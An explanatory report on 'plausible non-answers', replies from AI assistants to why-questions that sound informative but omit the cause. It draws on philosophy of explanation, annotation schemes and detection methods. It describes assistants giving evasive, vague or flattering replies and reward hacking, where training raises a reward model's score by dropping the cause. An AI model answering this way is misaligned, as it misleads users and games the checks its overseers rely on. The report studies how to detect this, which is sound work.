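# Plausible Non-Answers from AI Assistants

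## What a plausible non-answer is and how assistants are trained

A plausible non-answer is a response to a why-question that stays on topic and reads like an answer but never gives the cause. A why-question is any question that asks what caused or explains something, whether or not it contains the word "why". AI assistants, the chat programs that companies build on large language models, give such responses, and so do people.

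Suppose someone asks why new airliners cruise no faster than those of the 1960s. An assistant might reply that flying faster would be costly and technically complex. That is true but explains little, since the same could be said of most things engineers choose not to do. The answer is that shock waves form over the wing as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, and drag then climbs steeply, so flying a little faster burns much more fuel.

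The premise of the question is sound. A 2009 expert column from the MIT School of Engineering, *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, gives cruising speeds of about 480 to 510 knots for airliners of the time, compared with 525 for the Boeing 707. The physics is also correct. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it becomes supersonic while the aircraft is still below the speed of sound. This pocket of fast air usually ends in a shock wave, an abrupt jump in pressure. Mason (2006), in *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings*, explains that the shock creates drag directly and that the pressure jump adds friction by thickening the layer of slowed air along the wing's skin. Both effects get worse as the shock strengthens, and Mason concludes that this rapid rise in drag limits cruise speed. Airliners cruise below the speeds at which drag rises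 steeply. *Operational Implications of Cruise Speed Reductions* gives typical long-range cruise speeds of about Mach 0.77 for narrow-body jets and 0.82 for wide-body ones, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound.

How much more fuel would an airliner burn if it flew faster? In the early 2000s Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, a design it never built, which would have flown at Mach 0.96 to 0.98, 15 to 20% faster than usual. Norris reported in *Flight International* that an alternative aircraft flying at the usual speed would burn around 10% less fuel. The Sonic Cruiser would therefore have burned about 11% more than the alternative, even though Boeing had designed it for speed from the start. Airbus, a competitor, put the Sonic Cruiser's consumption at 40% above that of current jetliners, according to *The Sonic Cruiser*. The two figures have different baselines, and both came from firms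 with something to sell, so they are best read as a sign that the faster aircraft would have burned more fuel, but that the amount was disputed.

Shock waves are not quite the full explanation. Mark Drela, the professor who answered the question for MIT School of Engineering, emphasizes engines. Modern ones send most of their air around the turbine instead of through it, and they work best at somewhat lower speeds. So the drag rise explains the speed ceiling, and the engines help explain why today's aircraft cruise a little slower than the 707. But Drela's reply begins by saying that the main issue is fuel economy, and that statement alone would have been very close to the non-answer.

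### Neighbouring failures

Several better-known failures superficially resemble plausible non-answers. Abstention means openly saying that one does not know or will not answer, and a refusal is an abstention in which one will not answer. The examples below are all invented replies to the airliner question.

| Response | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible non-answer | On topic, reads like an answer, no cause | "Flying faster would be costly and technically complex." |
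| Refusal | Openly declines | "I can't discuss aircraft performance." |
| Abstention for want of knowledge | Openly admits ignorance | "I don't know why cruise speeds stopped rising." |
| Hallucination | States something false or invented with confidence | "A 1974 treaty caps airliners at 500 knots." |
| Flattery | Praises or agrees with the asker | "What a sharp observation. Progress really has stalled." |
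| Padding | Adds words without information | "Speed has fascinated travellers since the dawn of the jet age." |

These can occur together. A response may open with flattery and pad for a paragraph before naming shock waves as the cause. It is tiresome, but it is still an answer, because the cause remains when the padding is removed. Removing the padding from a non-answer leaves only "costly and complex", which doesn't identify a cause.

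A simple explanation can still answer the question, though a careless reader could mistake it for an empty one. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) assembled 13,392 why-questions to study whether language models can fit explanations to a reader's education. For the question of why the sky is blue, it contrasts a high-school explanation, that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, with a graduate one, that the scattering depends on the inverse fourth power of wavelength. Both explanations give a cause. The study examines how well an explanation suits its reader and does not count explanations that lack a cause.

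Research on exactly that behaviour is scarce, so most of the evidence has to come from related categories. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, speech produced with indifference to truth, to language models. Its categories include empty rhetoric (fluent language that adds no substance), weasel words (vague qualifiers that dodge a firm statement) and paltering (literally true statements intended to mislead). The paper distinguishes partial truths and ambiguous wording from both hallucination and sycophancy, the research term for flattery and excessive agreement. These categories are close to the plausible non-answer but don't fully describe it. The paper's example of weasel words is a claim that a product "may" help in "some" cases, whereas the airliner non-answer firmly states the wrong thing, without hedging. Paltering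 requires an intent to mislead, but an answer that leaves out the cause is a non-answer even without that intent.

Vagueness is closer to what this report means by a plausible non-answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for responses that make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. When a user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise, a specific response begins with the reduction of visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Many plausible non-answers are vague in this way, but a response can also be specific and still miss the cause. An assistant could reply to the airliner question that Concorde flew at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003 and served a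 small high-end market. Those details are correct and checkable, but they don't explain why ordinary airliners still fly at the speeds they do.

All this makes the behaviour easy to miss. Nothing in a typical plausible non-answer is false, so a sentence-by-sentence fact-check finds no error. It shares its vocabulary with the question, so it also passes a check for relevance. Even a measure built to catch indifference to truth may miss it. The Bullshit Index of Liang and colleagues rises as a model's explicit claims correspond less closely to the probability it internally assigns to them, and a model would presumably assign a high probability to "flying faster is costly" while also claiming it is true. The response leaves out the answer, and the person best placed to notice is someone who already knows it, who is seldom the person asking. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, without testing it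 directly, that vague statements may be penalised less in training data because they are harder to falsify.

### How developers turn text into an assistant

Such a habit could come from the way developers train assistants. Laboratories vary the details and repeat or mix the stages, but the stages themselves are much the same.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict general text. It receives a very large body of writing, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Given the airliner question, a base model may continue with an expert's explanation, a forum reply about cost, or three more questions about aeroplanes, depending on what tends to follow such a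 sentence in the text it learned from.

Developers then fine-tune the model by collecting prompts, pairing each with an example answer written by a person or another model, and training the model to predict those answers. Both stages count as imitation training because the model is still learning by prediction. The training score depends only on how well the model predicted each token of the example, and no separate term measures whether the example answer to a why-question contained a cause. If the example stops at "costly and complex", the model learns to stop there.

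The next stage brings in judgments of quality. Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the raters' choices. In the form that Bharadwaj and colleagues give, for a question Q and two responses R₁ and R₂ with reward scores W:

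P(R₁ preferred to R₂) = σ(W(Q, R₁) − W(Q, R₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the airliner non-answer a score of 2.0 and the shock-wave answer 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the non-answer is about 69%. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the prediction the same, because it depends only on the difference.

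Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters picked the non-answer in 69 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is again about 0.8. The reward model is trained only on which response each rater chose, not on the rater's reasons. One rater may have liked the plain wording, another may have doubted the sentence about shock waves, and a third may have been in a hurry.

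In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. No person reads most of these responses, so the reward model's errors go uncorrected unless someone looks for them. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. A reward model with the 0.8 gap above would encourage reward hacking, because the assistant would score higher on that question by leaving out the shock waves.

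Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the grading to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's responses. A judge can compare two responses directly, and the share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. It can also use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question, and mark each criterion as met or unmet. A rubric score depends heavily on who wrote the rubric. For example, a rubric for the airliner question might give 2 points for addressing cruise speed, 3 for mentioning cost or fuel, and 5 for explaining that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. The non-answer would get 5 points out of 10 without containing the cause. If a hurried rubric writer left out the last criterion, it would get full marks. Developers use judges and rubrics both to test finished models and to supply the reward during training,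 when an assistant can learn bad habits from gaps in the grading.

An assistant could learn to give non-answers at any of these stages. The training text may contain many of them, raters may like them, or graders may fail to notice them. Each cause needs a different fix.

Anyone who wants to reduce plausible non-answers first has to decide whether a single response contains the cause, on grounds that a second reader would accept. The next step is to count non-answers over thousands or millions of responses, separating cases where the assistant lacked the answer or had a good reason to hold back from cases where it could have given the cause and did not. With a trustworthy count, developers can compare models before and after each stage of training to find where the habit arises. Penalties should come last, because a developer who starts by penalizing whatever looks vague gives the model an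 incentive to invent detail. Invented detail can look very good. The nonexistent 1974 treaty in the table, for example, has a date, a number and a cause.

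## How to judge whether a response answers a why-question

To judge whether a response answers a why-question, a grader needs to know what the asker is comparing the facts with. Two people could ask about airliner speeds in the same words and need different answers. One who expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they did when jets replaced propeller aircraft, needs to hear about shock waves and drag, while one who has noticed that today's airliners are a little slower than the Boeing 707 needs to hear about engines.

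In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considers the question of why Adam ate the apple. It may mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but doesn't answer the first. Van Fraassen calls the set of possible outcomes, including the one that happened, the contrast class. The alternatives that didn't happen are called foils.

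In van Fraassen's theory a why-question Q has three parts:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

In a why-question, Pₖ is the fact to explain, X is the contrast class (Pₖ and its alternatives), and R is the kind of reason the asker wants. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true only if Pₖ happened, nothing else in X happened, A is true, and A is a reason of kind R.

R is easy to overlook. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true and names a cause, but it is cheeky if the father wanted to hear that guests were coming. If they were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same reply would tell him what he needed to know.

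Philosophers still disagree about how much of this depends on context. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the view that an explanation's truth depends on a contrast and a kind of relevance supplied by the context. A grader doesn't need to resolve that dispute to judge whether the asker got what they asked for. The psychologist Denis Hilton's (1991) unit of analysis, the question and answer together, is the right one for this purpose because a grader can't identify a non-answer from the response alone.

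### The contrast test

A response passes the contrast test if it separates the fact from its foil. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton proposes the difference condition, under which an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, when there is a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Both causes are real, but the drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the missing reserves explain why it struck India and not other countries. If other countries had a drought too, the drought can't explain why India starved and they did not.

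Lipton's condition rules out some causes that David Lewis's would accept. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis proposed that a contrastive question asks for a cause that would not also have led to the alternative. For example, he went to Monash University in Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice. It would still meet Lewis's condition, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford.

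An answer to the airliner question should explain why cruise speeds rose sharply when jets replaced propeller aircraft but have stayed roughly flat since. "Costly and technically complex" doesn't explain this, because the first jets were also expensive and complicated, and airlines bought them anyway. The steep rise in drag can explain it, because propeller airliners flew well below the speeds at which it sets in, while jets already fly close to them.

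Often there is no second case to compare. Lipton concedes that the condition is hard to apply when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. The warmer air made the difference, but there is no second thermometer. A grader then has to imagine the foil and decide whether the stated cause would be missing from it. According to Lipton, real comparisons are often a substitute for this. People compare a patient with a healthy neighbour because they cannot observe the same patient without the disease.

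### The swap test

A quicker check is whether the same sentence would serve equally well as a reply to many other questions. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes maxims that people expect one another to follow when they talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a contribution should be as informative as required and no more so (Quantity), true (Quality), relevant (Relation) and clear (Manner). The airliner non-answer is true, relevant and clear, but not informative enough.

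In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) applied Grice's maxims to chatbots. They count a generic reply as a violation of Quantity when the system could have given a better one. Their generic reply was "I don't know", which is easy to recognise. A plausible non-answer has the same fault but is harder to recognise because it looks informative.

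Lewis suggests judging how much information an explanation carries by what it rules out. One of the seven ways he lists that an explanation can disappoint is by being true but weak, so that it excludes few of the ways the event might have come about. He discusses the old joke about the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis notes that even this carries some information, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and that crooked merchants are secretly giving the patients a real sedative. "Costly and complex" is similarly weak, since it counts against a legal speed limit, or against passengers preferring slow flights, but leaves nearly every other explanation open.

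To apply the swap test, a grader tries the response on unrelated questions, changing only the nouns. For example, an assistant asked why most cities leave their power lines above ground might say, "Burying them would be costly and technically complex." With the nouns changed, that response would also fit the questions of why dry countries don't desalinate more seawater and why there is so little tidal power. A specific response such as "Drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound" wouldn't fit any of these questions.

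The swap test is easy to apply because the grader doesn't need to know the correct answer. But a non-answer can pass it more easily than the other two tests, since any sentence with a proper name is hard to reuse elsewhere, even if it doesn't answer the question.

### The change test

One test is whether a reader could use the response to say what change would alter the outcome. This test comes from the work of James Woodward, who holds that explanatory relationships could in principle be used for manipulation and control. They show how the thing to be explained would change if something else were changed. Nobody has to be able to make the change in practice. For example, the Moon's pull explains the tides although no one can move the Moon.

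A reader of the shock-wave answer can say that an airliner could cruise faster without burning as much extra fuel if strong shocks formed on its wings only at higher speeds. After the non-answer, the reader can say only that airliners would be faster if faster flight were cheaper and simpler. A lenient grader might accept that as a prediction, but it doesn't identify anything to change, because the response left out what the money would be spent on and what was complex. The grader should therefore insist on a specific change that an engineer, an airline or a government could at least picture making.

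Here is how four responses to the airliner question fare:

| Response | Contrast test | Swap test | Change test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flying faster would be costly and technically complex." | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "Drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns much more fuel." | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "Concorde flew at just over twice the speed of sound until 2003." | Fails | Passes | Fails |
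| "A 1974 treaty caps airliners at 500 knots." | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The treaty doesn't exist, but a response that cites it still passes the tests. If the treaty were real, it would separate today's airliners from faster ones, it would fit no other question, and repealing it would be an obvious change to make. The tests check only whether a response has the form of an answer, so a grader also needs to check whether it is true, against a reference answer or a reliable source. Van Fraassen's definition likewise treats truth as a separate condition.

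### Hard cases

A difference in cost is sometimes the whole answer. Suppose a school bought grey laptops instead of blue ones that were identical except for the price. "The grey ones were cheaper" passes the contrast test because price is the only difference between the two. It also passes the change test, because a discount on the blue ones might have altered the choice. But it clearly fails the swap test, because it would explain many other purchases equally well. When a response fails the swap test, the grader should therefore reread the question, and should never decide the label on that result alone. When the answer is about cost, the grader can check whether the response makes clear what costs more, and compared with what.

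Many events have several causes, and a response that gives only one of them is not evasive. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen adds that these explanations can't simply be merged, because the planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what would have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. A reference answer should therefore list every cause that fits the foil, and a response should get credit for any important one. It is harder to say how much credit, since Lipton leaves open what an explanation needs when several differences separate fact from foil, especially when some of them have opposing effects.

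If nobody knows the cause, the maxims conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. The honest course is to say that the cause is unknown and then give whatever is known. That can include negative information, which Lewis counts as explanatory. For example, a listener who is told that a CIA man was present only by coincidence when a dictator suddenly died learns that there was no plot.

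A short answer may be all the asker needs. Lewis observes that answers to why-questions are always partial, because the full causal history of anything is enormous, and that the line between enough and too little is fuzzy. "Air pushes back much harder near the speed of sound" would be enough for a ten-year-old, although it leaves out the wing, the shock waves and the fuel.

Finally, the question's premise may be false. If a user asks why airliners have become twice as fast since the 1960s, the assistant should reply that they haven't. Van Fraassen calls such a reply a correction, and graders should not mark it down for lacking an explanation.

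### Labels that researchers already use

Researchers who study politicians and executives have long sorted answers from evasions. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) has the scheme closest to what a grader of AI assistants needs. Its data come from 287 interviews with US presidents from 2006 to 2023. Splitting multi-part questions into single ones produced 3,445 question-response pairs. Annotators gave each pair one of nine labels, grouped into three levels of clarity: a clear reply has only one interpretation, a clear non-reply openly withholds the information, and an ambivalent reply looks like a valid answer but can be read in more than one way.

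The last column below gives the nearest label for a why-question put to an assistant. It is not part of their scheme.

| Clarity level | Label | What the speaker does | Pairs | Nearest label for a why-question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information requested | 1,051 | Answer |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Implies it without stating it | 488 | Answer, if the cause is easy to infer |
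| Ambivalent | General | Is too general for the question | 386 | Plausible non-answer |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives one component of it | 79 | Partial answer |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on topic, then makes another point | 381 | Plausible non-answer |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | 704 | None (off topic) |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses to answer | 145 | Abstention |
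| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Admits to not knowing | 119 | Abstention |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | 92 | None (wait for the next reply) |

The ambivalent level is too mixed to stand in for plausible non-answers. It holds 2,038 pairs, 59% of the total, but 567 of those contain implied or partial answers, and in another 704 the response ignores the question. Only the "general" and "deflection" categories, which together hold 767 pairs (22% of the total), come close to responses that are on topic but lack the substance of an answer. The interviews also contain questions of every kind, including some that don't ask for a cause, such as "Did you enjoy the film?"

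A response can also be clear without explaining much. "Flying faster would be costly and technically complex" has only one plausible reading, so an annotator considering only ambiguity might call it a clear reply, while one considering specificity would call it general. Thomas and colleagues' decision to leave out the speaker's intentions is worth copying. Annotators judge what the response does for the listener, so they don't have to decide whether a president or a language model meant to evade.

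Studies of earnings calls, in which company managers take questions from financial analysts, use a narrower scheme. *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* (Zakolyukina, Gow and Larcker) measures only explicit non-answers. Overfelt (2021), in *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*, describes its three categories. The manager declines to disclose something ("refuse"), lacks the information at that moment ("unable"), or offers to discuss it later ("after-call"). All three are abstentions, so a call that scores low on this measure can still contain many plausible non-answers.

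Overfelt also reports an exchange that shows the gap. A journalist asked Delta Air Lines' interim co-chief financial officer how many passengers the airline had banned in the previous week for not wearing masks. "A number," he replied. "Not a huge number, but a number." He didn't refuse to answer, say he didn't know or offer to talk later.

### A four-label coding sheet

Four labels are enough to distinguish the important cases for AI assistants. The coder writes down the foil and the known causes before reading any responses, so that a fluent response can't influence what counts as the cause. The coder should treat each part of a multi-part question as a separate item, as in the interview study.

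| Label | Rule | Sample response to the airliner question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Gives a cause that separates the fact from the foil | "Jets already cruise just below the speed where shock waves make drag shoot up." |
| Partial answer | Gives a specific part of the cause but leaves out a step the asker needs | "A faster airliner would burn a lot more fuel on every flight." |
| Abstention | Openly says that it does not know or will not answer, and gives no cause | "Speeds did level off, but I'm not sure why and would rather not guess." |
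| Plausible non-answer | Stays on topic, gives no such cause and does not admit it | "Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound but retired in 2003. Manufacturers today weigh speed against a range of technical and commercial factors." |

The sample answer is one short sentence that doesn't mention fuel or money. A coder who expected those words might hesitate, but the answer states the cause, and a reader can see that a wing with weaker shocks would change the outcome.

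The sentence about fuel is a partial answer because it identifies what gets more expensive. It passes the change test, since much cheaper fuel might make faster flights worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why the fuel bill would grow so quickly. "Partial answer" needs a stricter meaning here than in logic, where van Fraassen defines it as anything a direct answer implies. The shock-wave explanation implies that flying faster would be costly, so by that definition even the standard non-answer would count as partial.

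The abstention is easy to code. If the speaker had added that drag was probably involved, the coder would upgrade the response to a partial answer, because a hedged claim still gives information and coders label a response by its most informative part.

The facts about Concorde in the last sample are irrelevant, although it looks the most knowledgeable of the four. Saying that manufacturers weigh technical and commercial factors doesn't help either, because they also did so in the 1950s, when speeds were rising. Without the date, the rest would apply to almost any product.

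For each answer or partial answer, coders separately mark whether the cause it gives is true. The response that cites the invented treaty is therefore labeled "answer, false" and isn't counted as a success. Coders count off-topic replies and requests for clarification separately. A response that correctly denies a false premise counts as an answer.

### How well annotators agree

Two people who apply the same rules won't always choose the same label, and some of their agreement will be luck. Researchers therefore use statistics that subtract the luck. For two coders the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

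κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can be used with more than two coders, and 0 and 1 mean the same thing for them.

Thomas and colleagues had three annotators label the same 317 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 for the three clarity levels and 0.48 for the nine finer labels. The annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97). They agreed much less on whether a reply was specific enough to be "explicit" rather than "general" (0.58), which is the distinction closest to the one between an answer and a plausible non-answer.

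Liang and colleagues found far weaker agreement in *Machine Bullshit*. Ten people judged each of 30 responses on the paper's four categories. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric, 0.18 for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03, barely above chance, for weasel words.

The low agreement in the bullshit study has several possible explanations. Its raters only read short definitions before starting, while the interview annotators had a tutorial, a week of daily training sessions and regular checks by an expert. The raters also saw only the user's query and the assistant's response, which makes paltering especially hard to spot, because a reader can't notice an omission without knowing what was left out. The categories themselves may also be vaguer than those used for the interviews, and the study can't separate these explanations. A coder of why-questions who has no reference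 answer would be in much the same position as those raters.

The paper's LLM judge matched the majority of the raters on 70 to 90% of items, depending on the category, and on every item where at least eight of the ten raters agreed. Raw percentages can overstate agreement, though. For weasel words, the judge matched the majority 83% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.21. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 79%, which happens when nearly all the items get the same label.

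In a follow-up, Liang and colleagues showed 300 people the judge's verdicts and reasoning. Individual raters agreed with the judge 89 to 96% of the time, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably swayed them. Coders should therefore record their own labels before seeing anyone else's, including a model's.

No published study has measured agreement on the four labels proposed here. The interview results suggest that trained coders would agree closely on abstentions and might reach a kappa of around 0.6 on the line between answers and plausible non-answers. If two coders each marked 25 of 100 responses as non-answers with a kappa of 0.6, they would both mark only 17 or 18 of the same responses. Comparing only their totals would miss this disagreement because both totals would be 25.

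It makes sense to report agreement for each pair of labels as well as overall, and to keep a record of disagreements. Thomas and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, or by an expert's decision when all three annotators differed, but they also released every individual label. One careful coder could call a response like "the main issue is fuel economy" partial and another could call it empty. In such cases, the split vote is more informative than the final label.

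## How to detect non-answers across millions of responses

Two people with a coding sheet can label a few hundred responses, but a widely used assistant gives millions a day. To cover that many, a developer can run a series of checks, starting with those that need the least compute, and pass only suspicious responses to the next check. Simple text searches can run on every response, while the LLM judge, which needs more compute, runs on only a fraction of them.

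| Stage | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select the why-questions | Keeps questions that ask for a cause | Causal questions in unusual wording |
| 2. Match telltale phrases | Flags stock wording such as "it comes down to" | Empty replies in fresh wording |
| 3. Score specificity | Flags replies that would suit many other questions | Specific details that aren't the cause |
| 4. Run a trained classifier | Flags replies that resemble labelled non-answers | Kinds of non-answer absent from its training data |
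| 5. Ask an LLM judge | Looks for a sentence that names the cause | True, related sentences that explain nothing |

If each of the last four stages caught 90% of the non-answers that reached it, the four together would catch only 66%. A random sample of the responses that earlier stages cleared is therefore worth sending to the judge, to estimate how many non-answers those stages miss.

### Selecting questions and matching phrases

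Searching for the word "why" misses causal questions phrased in other ways and picks up requests such as "Why don't you write me a poem?" *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) includes a causal question from an earnings call that doesn't use the word. An analyst asks what exactly a company did for its employees that made turnover drop so much, and whether it was the wage increase. The manager replies that it was coaching, local recruiters and better training. A small language model that sorts questions by meaning would catch this question, but someone should still read a few hundred of the questions it discards.

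Filters on length and punctuation need the same care. Ma and colleagues started with 22.7 million question-and-answer pairs and kept 11.27 million, requiring a question mark, an answer of more than 30 characters, and at least 500 characters in the two together. These filters are reasonable for earnings calls, where managers talk at length, but on an assistant's responses they would throw out the airliner question and its one-sentence non-answer.

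Phrase matching takes very little compute, and the list of phrases can start with wording such as "a range of factors" or "it's a complex issue". But good answers also use such openings. For example, "It comes down to drag, which climbs steeply near the speed of sound" begins like a non-answer and then gives the cause.

Phrases can also point towards real answers. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes a system that judges politicians' replies and rechecks some that it first called ambivalent, in case they are real answers. In one variant, it rechecked a reply only if the opening matched a short list of patterns, one of which was the word "Because". This cut the rechecks from 120 to 3 and the wrong upgrades from 19 to none, although the gain in overall score could have been due to chance. An assistant's non-answer could also open with "Because" ("Because it would be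 costly and complex"), so a matched phrase is better used to decide what to check first than to assign a label.

### Scoring how specific a response is

The swap test checks whether a response would fit other questions equally well. A language model can measure this with a formula that researchers first applied to dull chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a chatbot on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. When they asked it "How old are you?", its top-ranked reply was "I don't know", followed by "I'm fine", with "Twenty-five" much further down the list.

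Stock replies win because they fit almost any message. A specific reply fits few messages, and it also has to share its probability with all the other specific replies, such as "Five" and "Eight". Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the probability that a reply has anyway, whatever the question:

score = log p(answer given question) − log p(answer)

This quantity is the mutual information between the question and the answer. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the factor by which the question raises the answer's probability. The probabilities below are invented, and those of real sentences are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.

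| Reply to the airliner question | p(answer given question) | p(answer) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It comes down to cost." | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.3 bits |
| "Shock waves push up the drag." | 0.015 | 0.00001 | 1,500 | 10.6 bits |

A system that picks the most probable reply would choose the first (0.25 versus 0.015), but the score ranks the second higher. By Bayes' theorem, the score also measures how much a reply would help someone guess the question. Reading the reply "It comes down to cost" makes the airliner question 2.5 times as likely as before, while reading the one about shock waves makes it 1,500 times as likely.

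Li and colleagues used the score to choose replies, and found that a full penalty on common wording also penalized fluent wording, so the chatbot sometimes picked ungrammatical sentences. To avoid this, they either penalized only the first few words or had the chatbot generate a long list of ordinary candidates and then reranked them. On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the share of distinct word pairs from 0.107 to 0.270. Asking for different words did not help as much. Adding a technique that rewards varied vocabulary increased the variety of words but not of meanings, so "I haven't a clue" could replace "I don't know".

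Detection is easier because the response already exists. The developer runs a language model over it twice, once with the question and once without, and takes the difference between the two log probabilities. This needs no reference answer, but it does need a correction for length, because the score is a sum over tokens and long responses can build up large totals. The simplest correction is to divide by the number of tokens. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) notes that the chatbot version also needed a length term.

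More seriously, the score rewards a response for repeating the question. "Airliners cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s because flying faster would be costly and technically complex" is still a non-answer, but most of its words become much more likely once the model has read the question. The score also shares the swap test's weaknesses, so the facts about Concorde would score well and "The grey ones were cheaper" would score badly. It is therefore useful for finding stock replies, which score low, but a high score is weak evidence that a response gives a cause. Li and colleagues tested the formula on much cruder replies than those of today's assistants, and its accuracy on plausible non-answers is unknown.

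### Training a classifier

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can then label new responses cheaply. Researchers usually report its quality as an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of its flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

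*EvasionBench* has the largest set of labelled evasions. Ma and colleagues sorted managers' replies to analysts into three levels. A direct reply fully addresses the core of the question, an intermediate reply gives related context but sidesteps the question, and a fully evasive reply refuses, ignores the question or goes off topic. They first tried five levels, but annotators disagreed too often.

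Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled the training examples. When they disagreed, they and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. The researchers then trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on 84,000 examples. One person labelled the 1,000 test replies, and a second relabelled 100 of them. The agreement between their labels had a kappa of 0.835.

The small model, Eva-4B, reached a macro-F1 of 84.9%, compared with 84.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 84.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.9% for GPT-5.2. The top three scores are within half a percentage point of each other, which suggests that a small classifier can match much larger models on this task. Label quality mattered more. The score fell to 80.6% when the last 24,000 examples used labels from Claude Opus 4.5 alone instead of the majority vote.

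Plausible non-answers would mostly belong in the intermediate category, where Eva-4B did worst. Its F1 was 80.1% there, compared with 92.4% for fully evasive replies, many of which are open refusals. Just over half of its 152 errors were direct replies that it labeled intermediate, often because the manager had hedged. For example, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, and the manager said, "We do expect it to occur soon." This answers the question, but Eva-4B classified the vague "soon" as evasion. Eva-4B also tended to label a reply direct when an analyst asked for a number and the manager listed specific actions instead, because the reply was so detailed.

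A second large test used the interviews with US presidents and the nine labels described in the previous section. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to reproduce the annotators' labels on 237 new question-and-answer pairs. Teams could predict the three clarity levels, the nine finer labels or both. The scoring was lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label.

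TeleAI won both parts, with a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three levels and 0.68 on the nine labels. The runners-up scored 0.85 and 0.61. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives the median for the three levels as 0.72. Whether TeleAI's 0.68 was an advance depends on the baseline. In their March report, the organizers say that it only equalled the best earlier system, but *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) reports that they later lowered that baseline to 0.57. They also raised the baseline for the three levels from 0.68 to 0.82, which makes TeleAI's lead there much smaller.

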